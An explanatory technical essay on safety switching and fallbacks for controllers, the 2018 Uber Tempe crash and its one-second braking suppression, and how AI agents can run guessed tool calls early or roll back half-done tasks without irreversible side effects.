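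*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) proves a time limit for some recoveries. In its simulated example, the system starts outside the safe region. The proof guarantees that an adaptive controller will bring it back within 2.324 seconds, and the controller took 0.528. A simpler controller without the safety margin brought the system back in 0.707 seconds, but the system then left again. A switch that waits for a controller to recover therefore has to check that the system stays in the safe region after it returns.

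The case for a strict switch is that nobody can know beforehand that a controller will adapt successfully. For a related reason, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought it would be impossible to certify an aircraft's automatic change to an adaptive controller after damage (*Certification for Adaptive Controls*, 2011). Useful assumptions about the damage are almost impossible to state, since part of a wing surface may have come off cleanly or may still be flapping.

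Much of the disagreement depends on whether the limit is at the edge of the recoverable region or well inside it. The switch can wait during a brief breach only if the limit is well inside, because the backup can then still take over. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) builds on this distinction with a method that lets the main controller work freely as long as switching to a certified recovery mode remains possible. The method needs an accurate model only of the recovery mode.

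### A deadline for recovery

In June 2026 Shojaei proposed giving the adaptive controller a deadline. If the system hasn't recovered by then, the shield takes over. The deadline comes from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past results to set a limit without assuming that they follow a particular distribution.

In general, the method works like this for recovery times. Engineers first collect n recovery times from trials that they didn't use to train the controller. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the times from shortest to longest, and take the one at position

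k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This time becomes the deadline T, and for a new recovery

P(recovery time ≤ T) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 trials and an error rate of 5%, k is 95. If the 95th shortest recovery took 40 seconds, the deadline is 40 seconds. The new recovery time is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 shortest.

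The guarantee holds only if the new fault comes from the same mixture of conditions as the trials. This is a strong assumption for a spacecraft, whose faults may be unlike anything its designers tested. In Shojaei's results, even a retrained controller recovered in only 57% to 67% of cases when faults fell beyond the original training range, and four times as much data from that range made performance worse. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems whose conditions are unknown and may change over time.

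The 95% is also an average over all faults, so the guarantee could hold even if recovery from a rare kind of fault nearly always took longer than 40 seconds. The guarantee doesn't limit the damage done when recovery is late.

Above all, the deadline doesn't show that waiting is safe. It limits how often the shield interrupts a controller that would have recovered. Whether the backup can still help after 40 seconds is a separate matter, and for that the system needs

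T + time the backup needs < time left before the point of no return

A spacecraft slowly turning away from the Sun may have many minutes for a correction, but a drone drifting towards a wall may have less than a second. A long deadline is useless for the drone, however good the statistics are.

Shojaei reports that with the certificate and a shield that accounted for adaptation, the controller remained "94.5% autonomous" while the shield still caught failures to recover. This is good evidence that a switch can avoid many unnecessary takeovers in simulation. But the certificate is weaker than the original Simplex proof, which covers every case within its model.

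### When there is nothing safe to switch to

A backup helps only if it is active, and the Uber test car in the next section had its emergency braking disabled. For many tasks, nobody has a backup that works from most of the states the main controller reaches. Even with its scripted recovery movement, *RESCUE* found no recoverable point in half the failed runs.

The model may also be wrong. If a switch is designed for a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but a wet road allows only 4, the car needs about 35.6 metres to stop with a half-second delay, not 26.25. The switch will hand over as designed, but too late to prevent a crash. Larger safety margins help, but they cause more unnecessary takeovers. Sensor errors have a similar effect, because the switch can't reliably determine whether a state is recoverable if the measured distance to an obstacle is wrong. *Towards Safe World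 Models* (2026) recommends that designers report the maximum delay, the backup's power over the system and its dependence on sensors, along with the safe states.

Some systems also have no state in which they can safely remain. A car can stop at the roadside, but a robot supporting a patient can't simply freeze or let go. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists controlled retreat, stable support and safe unloading among the alternatives to stopping, depending on the robot and its task. Each of these needs its own proof or check. Restoring a saved copy sometimes works for software, but it can't undo a person's fall.

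*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) gives the robot four fallbacks to try in order: stop safely, reverse to an earlier position with safe options, find a new plan, and ask a person to take control. A safe stop is always available only because the paper assumes that the robot can brake safely from every state in which it is allowed to operate. The paper also recommends that designers report how often a robot uses each fallback, because a robot that constantly stops can look safe without being useful.

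Aircraft can't stop in the air, so the first stored plan in the F-16 tests was to circle forever. The switch accepted a later plan only if it ended with the aircraft moving apart with their wings nearly level, so that they could fly straight on without colliding. The check covered collisions and the aircraft's flight limits but not fuel, which runs out in real aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling as a way to give people time to intervene, so someone still has to find a way to land.

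## The 2018 Tempe crash and a correction held back for one second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before it, and then delayed braking for one second. Volvo's automatic emergency braking could have served as a simple backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, which left the person in the driver's seat as the only backup.

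### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left where there was no crosswalk. The table shows how the software classified her and where it expected her to go.

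| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
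| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and it recognised an emergency and suppressed its braking for one second. When that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

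The operator looked down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before impact. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 had given slightly different figures. It put the first detection at about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph, and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before impact. It also listed the first classification as an unknown object instead of a vehicle. More importantly, it stated that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. KQED therefore reported that the car hadn't slowed down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. Volvo's built-in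 system was disabled. According to the final report, however, Uber's own software could brake fairly hard in an emergency, but only after a delay and only if this would prevent the collision. It also alerted the operator, but too late to help.

### How each new classification erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were, and didn't treat them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

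The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the same investigation, explains that the software stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. Suppose the sensors detect an object at three points, each a metre closer to the car's lane. Software that uses all three can predict that the object will enter the lane. But if it reclassifies the object at the third point and ignores the first two, it has only one position and no sign of movement. Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane, but each time her classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions that showed this.

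A stable but wrong classification would not have helped. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same classification for Herzberg long enough to use some of her tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It could predict that something would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continually classified it as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB found that Uber should have anticipated this risk. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its training prepared operators for people crossing in the middle of a block.

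By default, the car kept driving, like the snake in the real-time games. Each reclassification delayed when the software could detect its error, and the car kept getting closer to the pedestrian.

### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the software held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator when it began.

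After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. If not, it sounded the alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the suppression because the software sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist, and the car would otherwise have braked hard for them. A car that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The figures don't show how many of those collisions followed hard braking, but they make the concern understandable.

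The pause was useful for false alarms but could do little about a real obstacle that stayed in the way. It began only when stopping in time already required braking beyond the software's limits, and a second later the car would be closer and need to brake even harder. Unless the obstacle moved or the software found a way around it, the car would fail the second test too. Only the operator could then prevent the collision, and the software had not alerted her to act.

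### What earlier braking could have achieved

The stopping-distance condition from the previous section shows how much difference the lost second made. These results are calculated from the recorded speeds and are not NTSB findings.

At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. The later speeds imply that it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed

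19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 26.6 metres

to stop, about four metres too many. Its speed on reaching Herzberg's position would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second

or about 17 mph. An impact at that speed has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph.

Uber's limit was lower than the braking rate the car could reach. Tempe police calculated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9 metres per second squared. The next table compares the two rates for three starting times, assuming the brakes reach full force immediately.

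| Braking starts | At 7 m/s² | At 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds before the original impact | Hits at 17 mph | Stops 1.6 metres short |
| 0.7 seconds before | Hits at 29 mph | Hits at about 25 mph |
| 0.2 seconds before | Hits at 37 mph | Hits at 36 mph |

Even the strongest braking could barely have stopped the car in time. The car covered 1.6 metres in less than a tenth of a second, so a slight delay in the brakes would have used up the margin. Braking could more realistically have made the impact much less severe, but the one-second pause removed nearly all of that benefit.

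Removing the pause alone would have helped less than the table suggests, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. Under that limit, the car would have taken more than a second to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and would have hit Herzberg at about 31 mph.

To stop within both limits, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At that time the software still expected Herzberg to continue along the next lane. Because of that wrong prediction, the car missed its last chance to stop within those limits a second before the suppression began.

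Braking can also prevent a collision without stopping the car, if it gives the pedestrian time to get out of the way. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations she would have left the car's path before it arrived, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

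### When a correction is worth checking

Checking a correction reduces the risk of making a false one, but it uses up time in which a true one could help. A simple model, which is not part of the investigation, shows when the check is worth the delay. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real and q the share of false alarms that the check exposes. F is the harm done by a false correction, and D is the extra harm done by delaying a true one. Checking first is better if

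(1 − p) × q × F > p × D

Pausing to check an alarm can be sensible when the detector is unreliable but harmful when it is more reliable. Suppose a false correction does one unit of harm, delaying a true one does 200, and the check exposes 90% of false alarms. If one alarm in a thousand is real, the check prevents an average of about 0.9 units of harm per alarm and causes 0.2, so it is worthwhile. If one in a hundred is real, the check prevents about the same amount but causes 2 units, so the system should act at once.

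D also depends on how much time is left. A one-second check does little harm if the system has ten seconds to act, but in Tempe it took five-sixths of the time remaining. Designers can reduce D by having the system do something useful during the check, such as braking moderately or alerting the operator. Moderate braking would cause some false slowdowns, but they would be much milder than the ones Uber wanted to avoid.

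The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It mainly criticized combining the suppression with the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Together they left the car with fewer layers of protection, and Uber had already removed another by disabling Volvo's system. Uber and Volvo considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

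### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the suppression as the probable cause. The operator told investigators that she had been looking at the system's display and had not been using her phones, but records showed that her account had been streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

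The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This estimate seems cautious because it appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time to impact, although a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than one that holds its speed.

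The operator therefore bore some of the blame and was not simply the "liability sponge" Fink warned about. But an operator who relied on the software's alert would have had only 0.2 seconds to react. People are also poor at watching automation that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while competitors such as GM's Cruise used two (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that two other factors contributed to the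 crash. Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a different system. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. The car could now brake to reduce the severity of a collision, and its braking force could increase four times as fast. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and set rules with Volvo for conflicting commands, and Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

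Uber reported that false alarms had not increased without the suppression. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is little evidence about false alarms on Tempe's 45 mph roads.

The company also ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. In this simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began controlled braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. Recognising her earlier left enough time for an ordinary stop, which even the old software would not have suppressed.

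## Software agents that run a guessed action early

Uber's software held back an action while it checked whether the action was needed. A software agent can sometimes do the reverse and start an action before the check is finished, provided it can throw the result away. Computer processors have long run instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them, a technique called speculative execution. In an AI agent, a fast model guesses the next tool call, and the software starts it while a slower, more capable model is still choosing. If the slow model chooses the same call, the agent uses the result. Otherwise the software discards the result and makes the call the slow model chose.

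Suppose deciding takes six seconds and the call takes four, so that one after the other they take ten. If the software launches a correct guess at once, the call finishes at second four and the decision at second six, and the whole step takes six seconds. After a wrong guess, the right call starts at second six and the step takes ten seconds as before. If half the guesses are correct, the average is

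0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 seconds

The fast model can take up to two seconds to guess without reducing the saving, because the call will still finish by second six. But the saving can't exceed the shorter of the two times. If the call took 60 seconds, a correct guess would cut the total only from 66 seconds to 60.

### How the algorithm works

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to anything an agent has to wait for, including a model's decision, a search result or a person's reply. A fast model guesses the response, and the agent works out its next call from the guess. Suppose an agent needs to find out where a film's director was born. While it looks up the film, the fast model guesses the director's name, so the agent can already start looking up that person.

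Each step works as follows:

1. The agent works out its next call from what it knows so far.
2. If an earlier guess has already started that call, the agent waits for the result and goes on to the next step without making new guesses.
3. Otherwise, it starts the call. At the same time, the fast model guesses k possible responses.
4. For each guessed response, the agent works out which call would come next, starts that call and records it as pending.
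5. When the real response arrives, the agent returns to step 1. If its next call is among the pending ones, it has gained time. If not, it ignores their results.

Let q be the chance that at least one guess leads to the right next call, g the average time a guess takes and c the average time a real call takes. Over a long task, the share of time saved is

q / (1 + q) × c / (c + g)

This assumes that guesses succeed independently and waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Even perfect, instant guesses would save only half the time, because the agent makes no new guesses in a step that a correct guess has sped up. Guessing several steps ahead would raise this limit, but every guess along the way would have to be right.

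### Chess, shopping and web search

In the chess test, GPT-5 played with a high reasoning setting. While one player was thinking, GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting guessed its move, and the other player began analysing a reply to each guess. Ye and colleagues report these averages from five runs of 30 steps:

| Guesses per turn | Turns with a correct guess | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 11.8% |
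| 2 | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 19.5% |

At the accuracy achieved with three guesses, the formula would allow a saving of about 35% if guessing took no time. The actual saving was smaller, partly because a correct guess saves little time when the next position needs little thought. Extra guesses also helped less than independent ones would have, presumably because the fast model's second and third choices were weaker than its first. Three independent guesses, each with a 31.3% chance of being right, would include the right move about 68% of the time.

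The shopping test used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop. Fast models guessed the customer's next message and the calls needed to answer it, and got 22% to 38% of the calls right. The cheaper models took two or three seconds, while a person would need about 30 seconds to type the message. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agent could reply without waiting for a call in roughly a third of turns. That estimate seems optimistic for turns that need several calls, since the agent still has to wait if the guesses missed any of them.

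The web-search test used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. With three guesses, the fast model led to the right next search up to 46% of the time. A search counted as right only if its wording matched exactly, and stronger models often scored lower because they phrased their searches in more varied ways. The shopping and web-search tests measured only the accuracy of the guesses, so the time saved there is unknown.

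### What "lossless" means

Ye and colleagues call their method lossless because the agent should reach the same outcome as if it had done everything in sequence. This assumes that calls started on a wrong guess have no visible effects outside the agent, or that the software can roll them back. The agent may still spend more money, since the discarded calls use tokens too.

Ignoring a wrong guess is safe in chess, because the software never plays a move based on a guess. In the shopping benchmark, however, seven of the fifteen tools change records. If the agent guesses that a customer wants to cancel an order and the customer only wants to change the address, ignoring the result of the cancellation won't restore the order. Ye and colleagues therefore limit guessing to actions whose effects the system can reverse or repair, for example with a refund.

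A refund compensates for a purchase without undoing it, so it weakens the claim that nothing is lost. When *Atomix* (2026), a system for coordinating agents' tool calls, relies on a compensating action, the service provider and other observers may already have seen the original action.

Ye and colleagues also tested a version that they did not claim was lossless. A fast model adjusted a setting of the Linux operating system every second, and a slow model overruled it every 10 to 15 seconds. When the researchers started from a deliberately bad setting, the time within which the computer completed 95% of its responses averaged 37.9 milliseconds with both models and 54.0 with the slow model alone. Each guess took effect immediately, so a bad one could slow the computer until the next adjustment. That was acceptable here because each new setting replaced the old one and the only harm was a brief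 delay.

### Which actions an agent may run on a guess

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, sets a rule for deciding which actions qualify. The agent may run an action on a guess only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The action has no side effects. Generating text or looking up a record is the usual case.
- Running it again with the right input leaves the same final state as running it correctly once. For example, writing a phone number into a customer's record replaces the number that a wrong guess put there.
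- The software can hold back the action's outside effects until it has confirmed the guess, for example by keeping a message as a draft or leaving a transaction uncommitted.

If none of these conditions holds, the agent must wait, however much time it expects to save. Fareed's heading describes the permitted actions as "side-effect-free or compensable", but the last condition is stricter because it requires the software to withhold the effect. Charging a card therefore doesn't qualify merely because a refund is possible.

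Holding back an effect until the decision is made also keeps it from becoming irreversible too early. Gmail sends an email when its cancellation period ends, even if the sender is still checking it, whereas under Fareed's rule the release waits for the decision. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system for agents. It holds outside effects until it has validated the whole group of actions, and it guarantees true rollback only for local data.

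Fareed's condition about running an action again excludes deleting the wrong file on a guess, because deleting the right file afterwards leaves both files missing. This is easy to miss because programmers call deletion idempotent, meaning that deleting the same file twice has the same result as deleting it once. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting the wrong file on a guess is still a loss, even though deletion is idempotent.

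### Why the expected saving is not enough

Only after an action passes this rule does Fareed's method calculate whether the guess is worth its cost. Let P be the probability that the guess is right, S the value of the time saved and C the cost of the tokens. The expected value is

P × S − (1 − P) × C

The token cost counts only when the guess is wrong, because after a correct guess the agent would have had to pay for the same work anyway. In one of Fareed's examples, a correct guess saves five seconds worth one cent each, the tokens cost 1.65 cents and P is 0.733. The expected gain is

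0.733 × 5 − 0.267 × 1.65 ≈ 3.2 cents

Suppose the same figures applied to a payment, and paying the wrong supplier cost $200 to put right. The formula would still show a gain of 3.2 cents, because it leaves out the $200. Including it turns the gain into an expected loss of more than $53 per guess. To break even, the fast model would have to be wrong less than once in 4,000 guesses.

Adding the harm to the formula would help in principle, but someone would have to assign a number to the harm from every possible mistake. The agent would also need an extremely accurate estimate of P, and a few hundred past guesses can't establish an error rate of one in 4,000. Fareed's rule avoids both problems by excluding such actions from the calculation.

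The fast system's own confidence cannot safely replace the rule. Song and colleagues simulated sequences of 400 calls in which guesses came from the user's earlier requests. When the software ran every guess, it took an average of 124 wrong irreversible actions per sequence. Requiring a similarity score of at least 0.7 between the old and new requests reduced this to 40. Blocking every guess that used a tool labelled unsafe necessarily reduced it to zero, but about 41 correct guesses per sequence then had to wait for confirmation.

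In a separate test on benchmark requests, some wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995. A request to delete one file can look almost identical to a request to delete another. The block also depends on people labelling the tools correctly, because a dangerous tool marked as safe would not be blocked.

Fareed's method isn't strictly lossless either, because by default it accepts a guessed input that is close enough in meaning to the real one, so the outcome can differ from that of a sequential run. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data generated from its own equations, which can't show how often this would matter in practice.

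### Running guesses in a copy of the workspace

Coding agents constantly run commands that change files, and few of these would qualify to run early in the real workspace. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that runs guessed commands in isolated copies of the workspace instead, using sandboxes that can contain and reverse changes to files and running programs. The copies are copy-on-write, which means they share the original files and store only what changes. The system makes the changed copy the real workspace if the guess is right and deletes it if the guess is wrong.

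AOSpec accepts a guess only if the agent chooses exactly the same command and the files in the real workspace haven't changed since the copy was made. Suppose the fast model guesses that the agent will run its tests, and the software starts them while an edit to the code is still in progress. The agent does run the tests next, so the guess was right, but the early results are for the old code. AOSpec would discard them and run the tests again.

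Chen and colleagues limit this check to inputs and effects within the file system, so a command that reads a live price, sends a message or changes a remote database has to wait for the agent's decision.

AOSpec also predicts what a running command will return, and the slow model continues reasoning from the prediction. When the real output arrives, the software keeps this reasoning only if the prediction exactly matches that output. A wrong prediction wastes computing time but changes nothing in the workspace.

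Chen and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It reduced the average total time by 11.8% when the slow model needed 20 milliseconds per token, by 17.0% at 10 milliseconds and by 32.5% at one millisecond. At 10 milliseconds, predicting outputs alone saved 12.0% and running guessed commands alone saved 7.1%, so more of the saving came from predicting outputs, which involves no early action. The longest tasks benefited most. The time that 99% of runs stayed under fell by 42.8%, from 7,780 seconds to 4,449, while the median fell only from 229 seconds to 204.

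The researchers calculated these savings by replaying recorded runs, which let them compare every method on the same sequence of actions. A live agent might take different actions, and its computers might have less spare capacity to run extra copies.

In the same replay, their version of *Speculative Actions* saved almost no time. Calls lasting at least a second made up 17% of all calls but 97% of the time spent on tools, and starting such a call a few seconds early shortens the wait only slightly. Starting it several steps early would save more time, but the chance of guessing every command along the way fell from 20.9% for one step to 1.2% for five. AOSpec guesses only the slow command and ignores the steps before it, as long as they leave the files unchanged. *BunshinRL* (2026), which uses guessed calls to speed up agent training, likewise guesses only on tasks that have been slow before.

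AOSpec discards a copy if any file in the workspace has changed. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) records which files each command has read, so an edit to an unrelated file doesn't invalidate the result. File versions alone would not show that a server may keep running old code after an edit until someone restarts it, so the system holds back tests of the server until the restart is complete. It also blocks network messages from guessed commands, and waits for the agent's decision before running anything irreversible or impossible to trace.

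TomasuLLM made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three coding benchmarks, and an audit of 4,010 accept-or-reject records found no wrongly accepted results. The audit supports the system's checks on file changes and server restarts, but provides no evidence about the network effects that the system blocks.

### Requests that only read

A sandbox can't contain a request to someone else's server, so a lookup can leave several observable traces outside the agent's own software. Fareed nevertheless counts lookups as free of side effects and says that discarding one wastes only tokens. This conflicts with the paper's justification for its rule, which requires that a wrong guess leave no such trace.

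The simplest trace a discarded lookup can leave is a charge. If a company charges 50 cents per record, the lookup still costs 50 cents when its result is thrown away. Adding this fee to C in the earlier example turns the expected gain of 3.2 cents into a loss of about 10 cents, so the formula would correctly reject the guess. Limits on the number of requests are harder to price. A wrong guess may use up the last request the service allows that minute, so the right call has to wait. In the example at the start of this section, the step would then take longer than the original ten seconds.

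A log entry is usually harmless, but other people may act on it. Some credit checks leave a record that other lenders can see. If an agent runs such a check on a wrong guess, it can ignore the result, but the record remains. The check must therefore wait until the guess is confirmed, even though it only reads data from the agent's point of view.

A request sent on a guess can also reveal information about the user to whoever receives it. Suppose a user mentions a headache, and the fast model guesses that the next question will be about brain tumours and starts a search, but the user only wanted help writing to an employer about a day off. Discarding the search results keeps them out of the agent's answer, but the search company has already received the query.

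In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested twelve policies for handling requests sent early on a guess, using three datasets. Running calls early increased what an outside observer could infer about the user's intentions. Cleaning up afterwards didn't reduce this, and neither did allowing only read-only tools or approved services. The policies that worked changed or withheld the request before it left the agent.

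Ye and colleagues list web searches and email lookups among the calls that normally satisfy their assumption. That is reasonable if the only concern is whether the agent completes its task correctly. But any loss of privacy is irreversible once the request is sent, which happens before the slow model can reject the guess. An agent could still run the guessed search early on a copy of Wikipedia stored on its own computer, where no outside company would see it.

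## Changing a task that is half done

The systems in the previous section discard a wrong guess before the agent has decided anything. An agent's instructions can also change after it has acted on a decision. Suppose an agent organising a staff dinner has searched for venues, drafted a budget and booked an indoor hall when the user writes that the dinner should be an outdoor barbecue. Every step was right when the agent took it, but the booking no longer fits the task.

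According to Zhai and colleagues, most agent software makes the user either wait for a task to finish or interrupt it and lose the work. Their alternative lets the user send messages while the task is running. The software checks for new messages after each step and, if it finds one, works out what to undo before the agent continues. Because it checks between steps, an action that has already started runs to its end, even if a new message has made it wrong.

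### What a change of plan costs

Software can always restore the agent's own record, so how hard it is to change a task depends on what the agent has done to the world. Zhai and colleagues use the letters R, K and X for the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions described in the first section, and I for actions that don't change the world, such as reading a file. An action a is reversible if it has an inverse a⁻¹, meaning that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. Compensation for a K action has to make the result acceptable under the new instructions.

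The letter I stands for "idempotent". Deleting a file is also idempotent, as the previous section explained, so the class's description is a safer guide than its name.

When a change arrives, the adaptation cost is

cost of compensation + cost of discarded work

The paper's central proposition gives the overhead that each completed action adds if it conflicts with the new instructions. Class I actions add none, class R actions add the overhead of performing their inverse, and class K actions add an unavoidable compensation. If the action belongs to class X, the agent can no longer fully meet the new instructions.

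The proposition follows directly from the definitions, as stated in its proof. If an action has no acceptable compensation, then by definition nobody can compensate for it, so no experiment could contradict the result. However, someone can still assign a particular action to the wrong class.

Better planning may prevent some of these costs. An agent that books the hall last, or first asks whether the dinner will be indoors, may have nothing to cancel. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the costs are inherent in the available actions and that no better algorithm can reduce them, but this is true only of actions already taken. They also recommend delaying irreversible steps, which is partly a matter of better planning.

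A related claim is too strong. The paper measures how adaptable a task is by the share of its available tools that belong to class I or R. According to the paper, if that share is s, a sequence of n actions will on average include at least (1 − s) × n with unavoidable costs. Suppose an agent has one tool for searching and one for paying, and it searches nine times and pays once. The formula predicts at least five actions with unavoidable costs, but only the payment has one. The prediction would be reasonable if agents used all their tools equally often.

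### Rolling back to the earliest conflict

The paper's rule for handling a change works as follows:

1. The software goes through the completed actions from the beginning. For each compensable or irreversible one, a language model judges whether it still fits the task.
2. The search stops at the first action that doesn't fit. Call this action number i.
3. The software undoes or compensates for action i and every later action that changed the world. For an irreversible action it can only call a fallback routine.
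4. It cuts the agent's record back to the end of step i − 1, and the agent makes a new plan from there.

Zhai and colleagues prove that i − 1 is the best point to return to. If the agent went back less far, the conflicting action would remain. Going back further would never reduce compensation or discarded work, and could increase either.

The proof covers only rollbacks to a single point, which undo every action after it. Suppose that after booking the hall, the agent ordered flowers for delivery to the organiser's home, and the user still wants them for the barbecue. Cancelling only the hall would cost $200. But the hall is the earliest conflict, so under the rule the agent also cancels the flowers for $50, bringing the total to $250, and then has to order the same flowers again. The theorem is still correct, because it doesn't cover cancelling the hall alone, but the rule isn't the cheapest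 way to adapt.

The rule's origin helps explain this. Zhai and colleagues point out that the four classes mirror the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long transaction into shorter ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If a later part fails, the system can run the compensating transactions for the completed parts, normally starting with the most recent. Undoing everything makes sense when the whole transaction has failed and should leave nothing behind, but a user who changes one detail of a dinner still wants most of it.

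The published algorithm also compensates for actions in the opposite order, from oldest to newest. This can cause problems when a later action depends on an earlier one. If the agent created a folder and then put a file in it, removing the folder first may fail or delete the file too.

Another gap is that the search in step 1 skips reversible actions, so a draft budget for an indoor dinner stays in place if the agent saved it before the earliest conflict. The optimality proof assumes that such actions never interfere with the new plan. Often they won't, but the agent still has to detect that the budget is out of date.

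Keeping the flowers would save $50 but require more complicated software. The software would have to check every later compensable or irreversible action instead of stopping at the first conflict, and it would have to know which steps depend on each other. If it cancels the hall, for example, it must also cancel the coach booked to take guests there. The agent's record must also include the actions the software kept, because otherwise the agent may order the flowers again. Cancelling everything after the conflict avoids these difficulties.

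### What StreamBench measured

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, their own set of three tasks with 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The main agent used DeepSeek-V3. A separate copy of the same model scored each result from 1 to 5 against the changed instructions. The table gives averages over 144 runs per method.

| Response to the change | Quality | Steps discarded | Repair actions | Tokens (thousands) |
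|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116.6 |
| Roll back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Carry on with the new instructions | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110.0 |

The difference in quality between the rule and a restart was small enough to be due to chance. The rule discarded far fewer completed steps but used 17% more tokens. Neither method came close to the agent that had known about the change from the start.

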